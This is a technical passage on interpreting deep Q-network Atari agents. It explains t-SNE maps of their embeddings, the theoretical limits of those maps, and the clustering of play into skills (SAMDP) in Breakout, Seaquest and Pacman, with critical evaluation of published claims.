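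Grouping decisions by predicted value also helps, because it shows whether predictions near 20 are followed by returns near 20. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such groups to correct Q-values learned from recordings of a simulated hopping robot, and in one test reduced its measure of calibration error by 21 to 23 percent. That measure compares predictions with targets one step ahead, so it does not replace a comparison with full returns.

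*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical reasons to summarise the errors with the mean absolute error rather than the usual mean squared error. The mean absolute error puts a tighter limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

The inspector should repeat these measurements on networks trained from different random seeds, since a peak that appears in only one network may be an accident of its training run. Starting the agent from states reached by human players, inserting short bursts of random actions, and editing the game can then show how quickly accuracy falls as the agent moves away from its usual path.

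These comparisons cover only the actions the agent chose, so they don't test how the network ranks the available actions. To test the ranking, the inspector can adapt the test suggested for "down" in Pong by forcing each action in turn from the same saved state. If the returns come out in a different order from the Q-values, the ranking is wrong. When the gaps are as small as those in Seaquest, it may take many repetitions to tell a real difference from chance.

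## Mapping the network's states with t-SNE

A value trace reduces each state to one number per action. The embedding φ(s), the 512 activations of the last hidden layer, contains much more information, but 512 numbers for each of 100,000 states are too many to read. The algorithm t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) plots each state as a dot, so that states with similar embeddings tend to lie close together.

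### What distances between embeddings mean

The output layer is linear, so the Q-values of an action a in two states s and s′ differ by w_a · (φ(s) − φ(s′)), where w_a is the action's list of 512 weights. This difference has an upper limit:

|Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)| ≤ ‖w_a‖ · ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If w_a has length 2 and the embeddings are 0.1 apart, the two Q-values differ by at most 0.2. A picture of the embeddings might therefore show which situations are equivalent for the network.

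Nearby states can still have different best actions. The action gap in Seaquest averages about 0.04, so a change of 0.2 in value can reverse the order of the top two actions.

The converse of the inequality fails, because states with the same Q-values can have embeddings that are far apart. Suppose an embedding had only two entries and the only action had weights (1, 0). The states (3, 0) and (3, 10) would both have a Q-value of 3, although they are 10 apart. The states (3, 0) and (4, 0) are only 1 apart, but their Q-values would be 3 and 4. In the real network, the embedding can change along at least 494 of 512 independent directions without changing any Q-value, or at least 508 in a four-action game such as Breakout.

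t-SNE uses the distance across all 512 dimensions and has no information about the output weights. A gap between two clusters in the map may therefore come from scenery that has no effect on the Q-values, or be left over from the random weights the network had before training.

Linear algebra can split each embedding into a part in the span of the weight vectors, which determines the Q-values, and a remainder that doesn't affect them. If a cluster disappears from a map of the first part alone, the difference that set those states apart has little or no effect on the agent's current choices.

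### How t-SNE draws the map

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, designed the algorithm to preserve neighbourhoods rather than distances. It first converts the distances between data points into probabilities. For point i, the probability of picking point j as a neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²),

where d_ij is the distance between the two embeddings, the sum runs over all points except i, and σ_i controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Suppose a point has three others at distances 1, 2 and 3. With σ_i = 1, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. With σ_i = 2, they are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.

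The user sets σ_i indirectly by choosing a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of these probabilities in bits, and it roughly measures the effective number of neighbours. In the example, it is 1.7 for σ_i = 1 and 2.8 for σ_i = 2. For each point, the algorithm searches for the σ_i that gives the requested perplexity. This σ_i is smaller in dense regions than in sparse ones, so a tight group and a loose group can appear about the same size in the map.

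The algorithm then averages the two conditional probabilities for each pair of points and divides by the number of points, n, so that all the p_ij add up to 1. This gives p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / (2n).

The map needs matching probabilities q_ij for its dots. For dots at positions y_i and y_j, q_ij is proportional to

1 / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²).

This is a Student t-distribution, which gives the method its name. It falls much more slowly with distance than the bell curve used for the data. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a flat map has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. If identical positions have a similarity of 1, two dots with a similarity of 0.01 would be 2.1 apart under the bell curve exp(−d²) but are 9.9 apart under the t-distribution. This leaves room for moderately distant points, but it also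 means that wide gaps in a map come partly from the formula.

Finally, t-SNE moves the dots to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

C = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence that t-SNE minimises is zero if every q_ij equals its p_ij. It penalises separating true neighbours more than placing unrelated points together. If a pair has p = 0.1 and the map gives it q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.23 to the divergence. If p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the pair's own term is −0.02, and the mistake increases the divergence only because it leaves less probability for other pairs.

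The dots behave as if springs connected them. Two dots attract each other if p_ij is larger than q_ij and repel each other if it is smaller. In van der Maaten and Hinton's procedure, the dots start in a tiny random cloud and move for 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps, the algorithm multiplies every p_ij by 4 (early exaggeration), which pulls groups together while they can still move past each other.

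The result depends on the starting positions, because the dots can settle in many different arrangements. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that map quality varied little from run to run, but the large-scale layout can change a great deal. In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, Kobak and Berens (2019) tested this on 15,500 artificial points in 50 dimensions, which formed 15 groups within three larger families. The default t-SNE map showed the 15 groups clearly, but the positions of the isolated groups depended mostly on the random seed. The table compares the t-SNE map with one from principal component analysis (PCA), which plots the data along the directions in which they vary most.

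| How much of the structure survives | PCA | Default t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each point's ten nearest neighbours | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Share of each group's four nearest groups | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Rank correlation between distances in the data and in the map | 0.85 | 0.51 |

Even t-SNE kept only 13 percent of the exact nearest neighbours. This matters little inside a round cloud of points, which has no finer structure to lose. The second row matters more for readers of game maps. With default settings, it is unsafe to conclude that two clusters represent related situations just because they lie side by side.

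Kobak and Berens recommend starting from the PCA positions instead of random ones, which preserves more of the layout and makes the map reproducible. They also combine the usual perplexity of 30 with a second one equal to 1 percent of the number of points. The second value may still be too small for some data. In one example from *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021), the complete structure began to appear only at perplexities above 30 percent of the number of points.

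### The Space Invaders maps

In their 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues let a trained agent play Space Invaders for two hours of game time and ran t-SNE on the embeddings of all the states, about 108,000 at 15 decisions a second. They coloured each state's dot by V(s), from dark blue for the lowest values to dark red for the highest, and attached screenshots to some.

The network gives high values to screens full of enemies and to nearly clear screens. Mnih and colleagues explain that the network has learned that clearing a screen brings a new one full of enemies. Half-cleared screens have lower values because less immediate reward is available.

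The colours change smoothly across much of the map, but this is weak evidence of learning. The network computes V(s) from the embedding, so by the inequality above, nearby embeddings have similar values. Any map that keeps neighbours together will therefore have smooth colours, even for a network with random weights. The finding about full and nearly clear screens doesn't depend on the map, since sorting the states by V(s) and looking at the screens would also show it.

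Mnih and colleagues also found states that lie close together in the map and have similar values even though their screens differ in the orange bunkers that shelter the player's cannon. They explain this by saying that the bunkers matter little near the end of a level. If they are right, the network has learned to disregard a visible difference that has little effect on future reward.

This reading relies on the two states being close in the map, but t-SNE penalizes placing dissimilar points together less than it penalizes separating similar ones. It still pushes dissimilar points apart, so closeness is some evidence of similarity. An inspector can check more directly by computing the distance between the two embeddings and comparing it with the distances between other pairs of states. They could also erase the bunkers from saved screens and measure how far the embedding moves. If the explanation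 is correct, it should move less at the end of a level than at the beginning.

A second map combines the two hours of agent play with 30 minutes of human play. The human and agent states form similar structures, and many of their clusters overlap. Mnih and colleagues conclude that the learned representation generalises to states produced by other policies, and that the agent goes through sequences of states similar to those in human play.

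The overlap supports a modest version of this conclusion, that the network gives many states from human play embeddings like those of familiar states. It doesn't show that the Q-values for those states are accurate, and the network that Witty and colleagues tested in Amidar overestimated the values of such states.

The overlap would also be more convincing if it were measured. If the human states were recorded at the same rate, they make up about 27,000 of the 135,000 points. With perfect mixing, about 80 percent of a human state's nearest neighbours among the 512-dimensional embeddings would be agent states. A much lower figure would mean the two kinds of play are easier to tell apart than they look in the picture.

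### The same map from weak and strong clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that distinct clusters in a t-SNE map do not imply equally distinct groups in the embeddings.

They measure the strength of a clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the clustering's score is the average over all points. Scores range from −1 to 1. A point with a = 1 and b = 5 scores 0.8, and one with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2.

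Their first theorem applies to any data set divided into clusters of at least two points. For any ε between 0 and 1, there is another data set whose silhouette score is ε times as large and which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. The possible maps are all arrangements of the dots in which the forces balance. For two clusters of equal size, a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

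The proof uses the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged. The addition multiplies every term in the formula for p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which then cancels. Suppose all distances are 1 within clusters and 3 between them, so that the silhouette score is 0.67. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44, which lowers the score to 0.04 but leaves the t-SNE map the same.

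The order of the distances also stays the same, so every point keeps its nearest neighbours and the weaker data set still contains the two groups. The theorem therefore concerns the strength of the clusters, and doesn't imply that t-SNE created them. A wide gap between two clusters in a deep Q-network's map is no evidence of a sharp division between two kinds of situation, because the distances between embeddings might be only a few percent larger between the clusters than within them.

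The exact construction needs far more dimensions than a deep Q-network has. One way to add C to every squared distance is to move each point by √(C/2) along its own axis, and Bergam and colleagues allow n − 1 dimensions for n points. A recording of 108,000 states has only 512 dimensions. Independent noise in the 494 dimensions that don't affect the Q-values would approximate the construction by adding almost the same amount to every squared distance, typically within about 6 percent. Real embeddings of similar screens don't have this independent noise, because the network computes them from the pixels without any randomness.

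Bergam and colleagues point out that the same property can also be useful because it lets t-SNE filter out high-dimensional noise. They drew points from two overlapping clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances between points became almost equal, but the map kept showing the two real groups. A low silhouette score therefore doesn't prove that a cluster in the map is meaningless.

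### What PCA changes

Studies of deep Q-networks often apply PCA before t-SNE. Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 states and used PCA to reduce each state's 512 activations to 50 numbers, which saves computation and removes some noise. They also used a faster, approximate version of t-SNE, since the time and memory needed by the original grow with the square of the number of points. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered the original impractical for many more than 10,000 points.

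Applying PCA before t-SNE discards dimensions with little variation, but it does not make the strength of a cluster readable from the map. Bergam and colleagues tested this with 1,000 points drawn from two clouds in 100 dimensions. They weakened the clusters by various amounts, applied PCA with different numbers of dimensions, and then ran t-SNE. The maps were no longer exactly the same, but data sets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar pictures.

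PCA ranks directions by how much a Q-network's embeddings vary along them, not by their effect on the Q-values. A direction with little variation can still determine which action has the highest Q-value, especially when the action gap is as small as in Seaquest. If PCA discards that direction, two states with different best actions may end up at the same point. An inspector can check for this by computing the Q-values from the reduced embeddings and counting how often the best action changes.

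### Different maps from nearly the same data

Conversely, Bergam and colleagues also prove that nearly identical data sets can produce very different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce for n points at a given perplexity, there are two data sets, one that can produce each map, whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In a demonstration, they started from 200 points that were all equally far apart. Changing the squared distances by at most 1 percent produced strikingly different maps.

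The theorem guarantees that such pairs of data sets exist, but not that a typical data set is so fragile. In the examples, the distances between points are all nearly equal. Game recordings don't closely resemble these examples, because they contain some pairs of states that are almost identical and others that are far apart. A histogram of the distances between embeddings would show how close a particular recording comes to having nearly equal distances.

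Adding a single point can also make clusters disappear. With perplexity set to 1, Bergam and colleagues construct one data set with a silhouette score of 0 under every possible grouping, and another with a score of 0.42 under the right grouping. After they add one suitable point to each, both data sets have the same set of possible t-SNE maps.

The added point is the average of all the others. In high-dimensional data, the average can be closer to every point than any two points are to each other, which makes it every other point's nearest neighbour. With a perplexity of 1, all the neighbour probability goes to it, so the groups do not show up.

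In experiments with more usual perplexities, adding one point at the centre of 400 points in 2,000 dimensions also destroyed a clear picture of two clusters. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. Disrupting the map of 2,225 BBC news articles, each represented by 1,024 numbers, took more added points. Adding 220 points chosen to connect different topics halved the map's silhouette score.

These were deliberate attacks, and an ordinary recording may contain nothing similar. One way to check is to count how often each state appears among the nearest neighbours of other states. If a few states have very high counts, perhaps blank screens between levels, that would be a reason to redraw the map without them.

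### Outliers move towards the crowd

Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't display extreme outliers, whatever the data, so an unfamiliar state may not appear as an isolated dot. They measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). In any t-SNE map with balanced forces, this ratio is at most 3.266 plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. In practice, it rarely exceeded 0.2.

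This happens because the averaged probabilities p_ij for each point add up to at least 1/(2n), however far the point is from the others. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this so that an outlier's position in the map would be well determined, but it also means that some of the other points always attract the outlier and pull it in.

Bergam and colleagues illustrate the effect with 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the normal transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together. In the news data, 1,100 added outliers, about half as many as the original articles, blended in without disturbing the clusters.

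Because of this weakness, a t-SNE map could place the edited Amidar states in which the agent failed beside familiar states, even though their embeddings were unusually far from the familiar ones. The same could happen to unusual states from human play in the Space Invaders overlay. A new state's distance to its nearest neighbours among the 512-dimensional training embeddings is a better measure of unfamiliarity.

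The same caution applies when an inspector adds altered screens to an existing map. t-SNE provides no formula for placing a new point. Kobak and Berens find the ten nearest points in the original data and put the new point at the median of their map positions. This works if the data already include similar cases, but it places any screen among the familiar states, even one unlike any the network has seen.

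### When clusters are certain to appear

Other theorems support the use of t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, show that during early exaggeration, the dots of a well-separated cluster contract quickly into a small ball. Two clusters could contract to the same place, but this is extremely unlikely with a random start. The standard settings satisfy the proof's conditions only up to roughly 20,000 points, and the contraction is slower for larger data sets, such as the two hours of Space Invaders.

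Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, went further and proved that the clusters also stay apart. In the resulting map, every dot is at least twice as far from the dots of other clusters as from those of its own. The theorem holds with high probability if the data meet these conditions:

- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average cluster size.
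- Each cluster has a typical squared distance b. No two of its points have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and every point has at least 51 percent of its cluster within b.
- Points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' values of b.

The number γ describes how uneven the distances within a cluster may be. The more uneven they are, the further apart the clusters must be.

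t-SNE can separate round, bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions when their centres are only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 512 dimensions, d^(1/4) is about 4.8, while a typical point is 22.6 from its own centre. t-SNE can therefore separate groups that overlap heavily, which a simple projection onto a plane cannot do.

These proofs guarantee that, under certain conditions, clusters in the data will appear in the map. A reader of the map needs to infer clusters in the data from clusters in the map, which the proofs don't justify in general. t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that are in the data. Bergam and colleagues cite work on real data sets with clear groups that t-SNE didn't show, even after reasonable tuning. These data sets violated the conditions set by Arora and colleagues.

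Game recordings also violate these conditions. The second condition rules out pairs of points that are much closer together than the rest of their cluster, and consecutive game states are such pairs. If the squared distance between two consecutive states is one hundredth of b, then γ must be at least 99, and with 108,000 states the squared distances between clusters would have to be more than 1,100 times b.

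### Consecutive frames form strands

Successive inputs to a deep Q-network share three of their four images, and the fourth usually differs by a small movement. The embeddings of successive states are therefore often close together, and a stretch of play forms a thin strand in the 512-dimensional space.

t-SNE is good at showing such strands. One of van der Maaten and Hinton's data sets contained photographs of 20 objects, each taken from 72 angles in equal steps. For many of the objects, the map showed a closed loop of views in the right order. These loops came directly from the pixels, without any neural network. Likewise, a neat curve in the map of a game may only show that the ball moved smoothly across the screen.

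The usual perplexity of 30 makes this worse. At 15 decisions a second, 30 neighbours cover two seconds of play. If the embedding changes smoothly, a state's effective neighbours could all be states within one second of it in the same game. The map would then mostly show which states were close in time, and show little about which situations in different games were similar.

A long strand can also break or tangle. Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE with default settings on points along a straight line. The random start folded the line over itself, and the algorithm couldn't undo the tangle. *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios* (2019) reports that UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, produced false knots and breaks when mapping a long, thin strip. One continuous passage of play could therefore appear as several clusters, which an inspector might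 mistake for distinct phases of the agent's strategy.

Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that game states violate the usual clustering assumption that data points are independent. They changed their clustering method so that a state joins a cluster only if the states just before and after it also fit. This gives tidier groups for describing a strategy, but because the method imposes continuity in time, the clusters can't serve as evidence that the network itself groups states by phase of the game.

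A better way to limit the effect is to record many games and keep only one state about every two seconds. Two hours of play would then yield 3,600 states, few enough for the original t-SNE algorithm. Another way is to keep all the states but set p_ij to zero for pairs from the same few seconds, so that each state's neighbours come from other moments of play. In either case, colouring the dots by game instead of by value makes leftover strands easy to spot. A cluster with states from dozens of games is more interesting than one from a single rally.

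### Checks on a map

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods such as t-SNE, recommends treating maps as a source of hypotheses to test separately. A map can reveal a group of states that nobody thought to look for, but showing that the group is real requires other evidence.

The most direct way to check the groups in a t-SNE map is to cluster the original 512-dimensional embeddings and see whether the same groups appear. Zahavy and colleagues instead clustered the states using three numbers for each, the two map coordinates and the value estimate. They tried other inputs, including the activations without t-SNE, but found this combination fast and the results good. Any distortion in the map therefore affects the clusters. Because the value estimate was an input, states in the same cluster also tend to have similar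 values, so that similarity can't count as a further finding.

The silhouette score should also come from the 512-dimensional distances, because it can be 1 in the map while being close to 0 in the data. The score needs a baseline, since noise can lower it for real groups and clustering algorithms divide even a shapeless cloud into parts with a positive score. One possible baseline is the score of artificial data with the same average and overall spread as the embeddings but no groups, clustered in the same way. It is best to choose the clusters using some of the games and calculate the score on the others.

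The inspector should then redraw the map with several random seeds and perplexities. For 108,000 states, a reasonable range would include 30 and about 1,080, which is 1 percent of the points. If two states share a cluster in nearly every version, their grouping doesn't depend on the settings. The distances between clusters are worth interpreting only if they are also similar in the 512-dimensional space. Starting every run from the PCA positions would make the maps look more consistent but hide their dependence on the starting point.

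A PCA plot is a useful check on a t-SNE map because it preserves large distances and outliers much better. It often merges groups that t-SNE separates, so a group that is missing from the PCA plot may still be real. UMAP is a less independent check. Bergam and colleagues found that, like t-SNE, it gives similar pictures for strong and weak clusters and hides outliers. *Statistical embedding* (2021) summarises experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which UMAP and t-SNE preserved the large-scale layout equally badly from random starting positions and equally well from informative ones. Agreement between t-SNE and spectral clustering, which finds groups from a network of neighbouring points, is also weak confirmation because, as Linderman and Steinerberger point out, spectral clustering works much like early exaggeration in t-SNE.

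These checks don't show whether the groups result from training. To test this, the inspector can feed the same recorded screens to a network with the same layers but random weights. Similar screens produce similar activations even in an untrained network, so its map may also contain strands and clusters, for example one for each level of the game. If a group is just as distinct in that map, it probably reflects how the screens look. Groups that appear only after training, such as late-game screens that lie together despite their different bunkers, are better evidence of learning.

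## From clusters of states to a description of the strategy

To describe an agent's strategy from the clusters in a t-SNE map, someone has to work out what the states in each cluster have in common and where the agent goes next. Zahavy and colleagues did this for agents playing Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, first by hand and then with an algorithm. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and found only three that visualise a deep Q-network's internal representation, two of them from the same team.

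### Reading the map by hand

The team recorded 120,000 states from a trained agent's play. For each state, they saved the embedding, Q-values, action, reward, time and screen. They reduced the embeddings with PCA, then used t-SNE, which introduces distortions, to draw a map of the states and a three-dimensional version with arrows from each state to the next.

They then coloured the dots by one property at a time. Some properties, such as V(s) and the time, came directly from the recording. Others were hand-made features that a program extracted from the game screen. For Breakout, these were the positions of the paddle and the ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether there was a tunnel, defined as at least one column cleared of bricks. If a whole cluster has the same colour, its states have the same value for that property.

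Finally, the team traced how play moved between clusters. Some groups of clusters had a clear entrance and exit. The team interpreted each such group as an option, or skill, which in reinforcement learning means a course of action that lasts many steps and has its own conditions for starting and stopping.

Writing the feature programs takes work for every new game. They also limit the description to properties that somebody thought to measure.

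### Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman

In Breakout, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left side of the wall. They differed in whether the ball was heading for the tunnel, on the right of the screen, or bouncing back from the tunnel. The agent stayed in these clusters until it finished the tunnel, and it always left through the same small region of the three-dimensional map. The value estimate rose as the bricks in the tunnel disappeared and was highest when the tunnel opened, much like the trace that Mnih and colleagues published. In the clusters that followed, the ball was above or below the remaining bricks, except in one cluster caused by a bug in the game emulator. Zahavy and colleagues summarise the strategy as digging a tunnel on the left and then keeping the ball above the bricks for as long as possible.

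Colouring the map by time showed that the agent had trouble when only a few bricks were left. It kept returning to the same states because the ball bounced around in a fixed pattern without hitting a brick.

The rules of Seaquest are more complicated. The player's submarine shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The player earns a bonus for surfacing with six divers, only refills the oxygen with one to five, and loses a life with none. The map separated states by oxygen level and by whether a diver was on board. The agent shot at enemies throughout. With a diver on board, it usually waited until the oxygen was critically low before surfacing, though in one cluster it surfaced with oxygen to spare. Without a diver, it rose almost to the surface and kept shooting there. It never visited the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers.

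The value estimates followed the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but they were no higher when a diver was available or on board. When oxygen is low, the agent loses a life if it surfaces without a diver, so accurate values should be higher with a diver than without. The agent's actions did depend on the diver, so the ranking of the Q-values changed even though the largest one did not rise. A map coloured only by V(s) would not show this dependence.

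This agent scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. Zahavy and colleagues attribute the low score to reward clipping and the long delay between collecting divers and being rewarded for them. The best Breakout agents of the time reached about 450 of 896 points, roughly one of the game's two screens, and the team suspected that the networks relied too heavily on the digits of the score. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including Seaquest.

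In the Pacman maze, an ordinary brick (or dot) is worth 1 point, and a bonus brick in each corner is worth 5. Eating a bonus brick also makes the ghosts harmless for a short time. The agent collected the bonus bricks at very regular times and in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. Other clusters contained states where the agent hid from the ghosts in the top-left corner, or where the bonus box was on the screen.

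Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the agent learned a policy based on locations and focused on the bonus bricks. The fixed order is limited evidence of this, because Atari games are close to deterministic and the agent acted at random only occasionally, so almost any policy would repeat its route from game to game. Clipping also made the reward for a bonus brick the same as for an ordinary one, so the agent may have sought bonus bricks because they made the ghosts harmless. Starting the agent in other parts of the maze would show whether it still heads for the corners.

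### Building the description automatically

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) criticise the manual method as tedious and point out that it gave no quantitative evidence of skills. They replace it with the semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning. It lists the states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another, and assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An SAMDP is a smaller model that replaces individual states with clusters and individual actions with skills.

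The clusters need to match the skills, and Zahavy and colleagues use a small maze to show why they might not. The agent walks to a ball and then back to the start. Both journeys pass through the same squares, so clustering by position mixes them. If the positions on the way back are mirrored into a second copy of the maze, each cluster belongs to one journey. They argue that a deep Q-network learns a representation that separates phases like these on its own.

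The team forms the clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each state to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its states. The inputs are the two map coordinates and the value estimate, rescaled to have equal spread. The time-aware version measures the distance from a centre to a window of states, from w steps before the current one to w steps after it.

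Suppose two centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and three successive states lie at 2, 6 and 1. On its own, the middle state would be assigned to the centre at 10, which is closer. With w = 1, the squared distances of all three states add up to 4 + 36 + 1 = 41 for the centre at 0 and 64 + 16 + 81 = 161 for the centre at 10, so the middle state is assigned to the centre at 0, like its neighbours. The team tried 15 to 25 clusters and values of w from 1 to 7. The largest window covers 15 decisions, or one second of play.

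### A short sequence by hand

Once every state has a cluster, the rest of the model comes from counting. Imagine a short stretch of Breakout with three clusters: A (ball below the wall), B (ball in an unfinished tunnel) and C (ball above the wall). The recording reads

A A A A B B A A B B B B C C

Each skill is a move from one cluster to another, and its length is the number of steps the agent spends in the first cluster before moving.

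| Skill | Times observed | Probability | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B to A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

In the real recordings, the team ignored very brief visits to a cluster and dropped moves with a probability below 0.1.

In the model, the ball has a 50 percent chance of breaking through on every visit to B. In the game, bricks stay broken, so the chance should rise from one visit to the next. A cluster can leave out such history, and the team acknowledges that an SAMDP need not satisfy the Markov assumption.

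The value of a cluster is the discounted reward collected on the way to the next cluster, plus the discounted value of that cluster. In matrix form,

v = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix, P contains the probabilities, k is the length of each skill and r contains the rewards. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that C is worth 10 and that A and B bring no reward of their own. Then

V(A) = 0.9³ × V(B)

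V(B) = 0.5 × 0.9² × V(A) + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ × 10,

which gives V(A) = 3.39 and V(B) = 4.65.

Zahavy and colleagues, Baram and colleagues, and *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) all print this formula with a plus sign instead of a minus. With a plus sign, V(A) would still be 3.39, but V(B) would be −4.65, which is impossible in a game without negative rewards. The plus is probably a misprint, since the team reports that the model's values were close to the network's, so a reimplementation should use the minus.

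### Choosing among candidate models

Different numbers of clusters and window sizes produce different models. The team compares them by four criteria:

- **Value error** is the distance between the model's values and the network's average value estimates in each cluster, divided by the size of the network's estimates. If the network's averages in the example were 3, 5 and 10, the error would be 0.045.
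- **Inertia** is the sum of squared distances between the states and their cluster centres. It is low when clusters are compact.
- **The intensity factor** compares moves between clusters with steps inside them. The example has 4 moves between clusters and 9 steps inside them. Zahavy and colleagues divide the first number by the second and prefer a low result, whereas Baram and colleagues turn the ratio around and prefer a high one.
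- **Entropy** measures how unpredictable the next cluster is, weighted by cluster size. A contributes nothing, since it always leads to B. B has two equally likely exits, so each of its six states contributes one bit.

The criteria can conflict. A short window gives compact clusters with many moves between them, while a long window gives looser clusters with fewer moves. The team therefore ranks all the models on each of the four criteria and looks for one that is first on every list. If there is none, they look for one in the top two on every list, and so on until a model qualifies.

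For Breakout, the chosen model had few moves between clusters and recovered most of the structure that the team had found by hand, including digging the tunnel. This agreement is only modest evidence for the model, because both descriptions come from the same kind of t-SNE map. Ben Zrihem and colleagues also looked at the average screen of each cluster in a model with 20 clusters. One cluster had a single main exit and an average screen that clearly showed the left tunnel, but two others had several exits and blurred average screens. A blurred cluster probably mixes several situations, so its label is less reliable.

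### How well the model fits

Baram and colleagues compared the chosen model with 10,000 models built from randomly assigned clusters. None of the random models did better on any criterion.

Random clustering is a very weak baseline. With 20 random clusters, successive states would fall into different clusters 95 percent of the time, although their screens are nearly identical. Any method that keeps neighbouring frames together would do better, even one that cut each game into equal slices of time. Time slices, clusters of raw pixels and clusters from an untrained network would all be stronger baselines.

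The team also reports that the model's values were close to the network's own estimates. But the value estimate was one of the inputs to the clustering, and the value error helped to select the model, so the method itself favored agreement. The network's estimates are also a doubtful standard because deep Q-networks tend to overestimate values, so an accurate model of the game could differ from them. Comparing the model's values with the discounted returns from games not used to build it would avoid both problems.

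In another test, Zahavy and colleagues used the model to work out the best move from each cluster, given the rewards and values. In most clusters, the agent chose that move more often in games that ended with a high total reward. The best moves also resembled the agent's behaviour in its highest-scoring games more than in its lowest-scoring ones, which they checked on games not used to build the model. This is better evidence because it involves actual rewards, but it is still a correlation. Nobody made the agent follow the recommended moves to see whether its score would rise.

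### The eject button

In their most practical experiment, the team tested whether the model could be used to detect when a game was going badly. They built an SAMDP from 100 games and estimated separate transition probabilities for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Then they followed 60 new games through the clusters. They stopped a game, or "ejected", as soon as its moves between clusters became more likely under the low-scoring probabilities than under the high-scoring ones.

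| Game | Average of all games | Average of games not stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | 36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | 20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | 4.7% |

The second average is higher because it leaves out the flagged games. The agent did not play any better, although Baram and colleagues call this a performance improvement. If half of the Breakout games had scored 400 and the other half 186, the overall average would be 293, and removing the weaker half would raise it to 400.

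The result suggests that the warning works to some extent, since removing games at random would change the average only by chance. The Pacman difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the papers give no error margins. They also don't report how many games the rule stopped or how early it stopped them, and a warning just before the last life is lost would be of little use.

The team's motivation was shared autonomy, in which a machine hands control to a person at critical moments. To test whether the warnings help with this, they would have had to save the game at each warning, let a person or another program take over, and compare the result with the original agent's from the same point. Comparing the clusters with a simpler alarm, such as a sharp fall in V(s), could also show whether they add anything.

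### Whether the clusters explain DQN's success

Zahavy and colleagues claim that their analysis explains why deep Q-networks work. In their account, grouping states lets the network learn a specific policy for each region of the game. Like Baram and colleagues, they also conclude that the network has learned an internal model of the task. They observed that similar situations lie together in the map and that play moves between them in a regular order, but they inferred that the network uses these groups to choose its actions and plays well because of them.

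The structure of Breakout could also explain the regular order, since broken bricks stay broken and any player who digs a tunnel plays first without it and then with it. The network also has no memory beyond its four images, so it cannot store the fact that it is in the middle of digging and has to choose each digging move from a screen that shows an unfinished tunnel. The "option" therefore describes the network and the game together, and need not correspond to a separate routine inside the network.

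Seaquest is also a difficulty for the claim, because its map had clear clusters and a well-defined refuelling skill, yet the agent scored about a twentieth as much as a human expert. In support of the claim, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the embeddings of five agents and found the weakest clusters in a DQN that performed poorly, with a silhouette score of 0.28 against 0.46 for the best agent. But the agents were trained in different ways, so this doesn't show that clustering causes good play.

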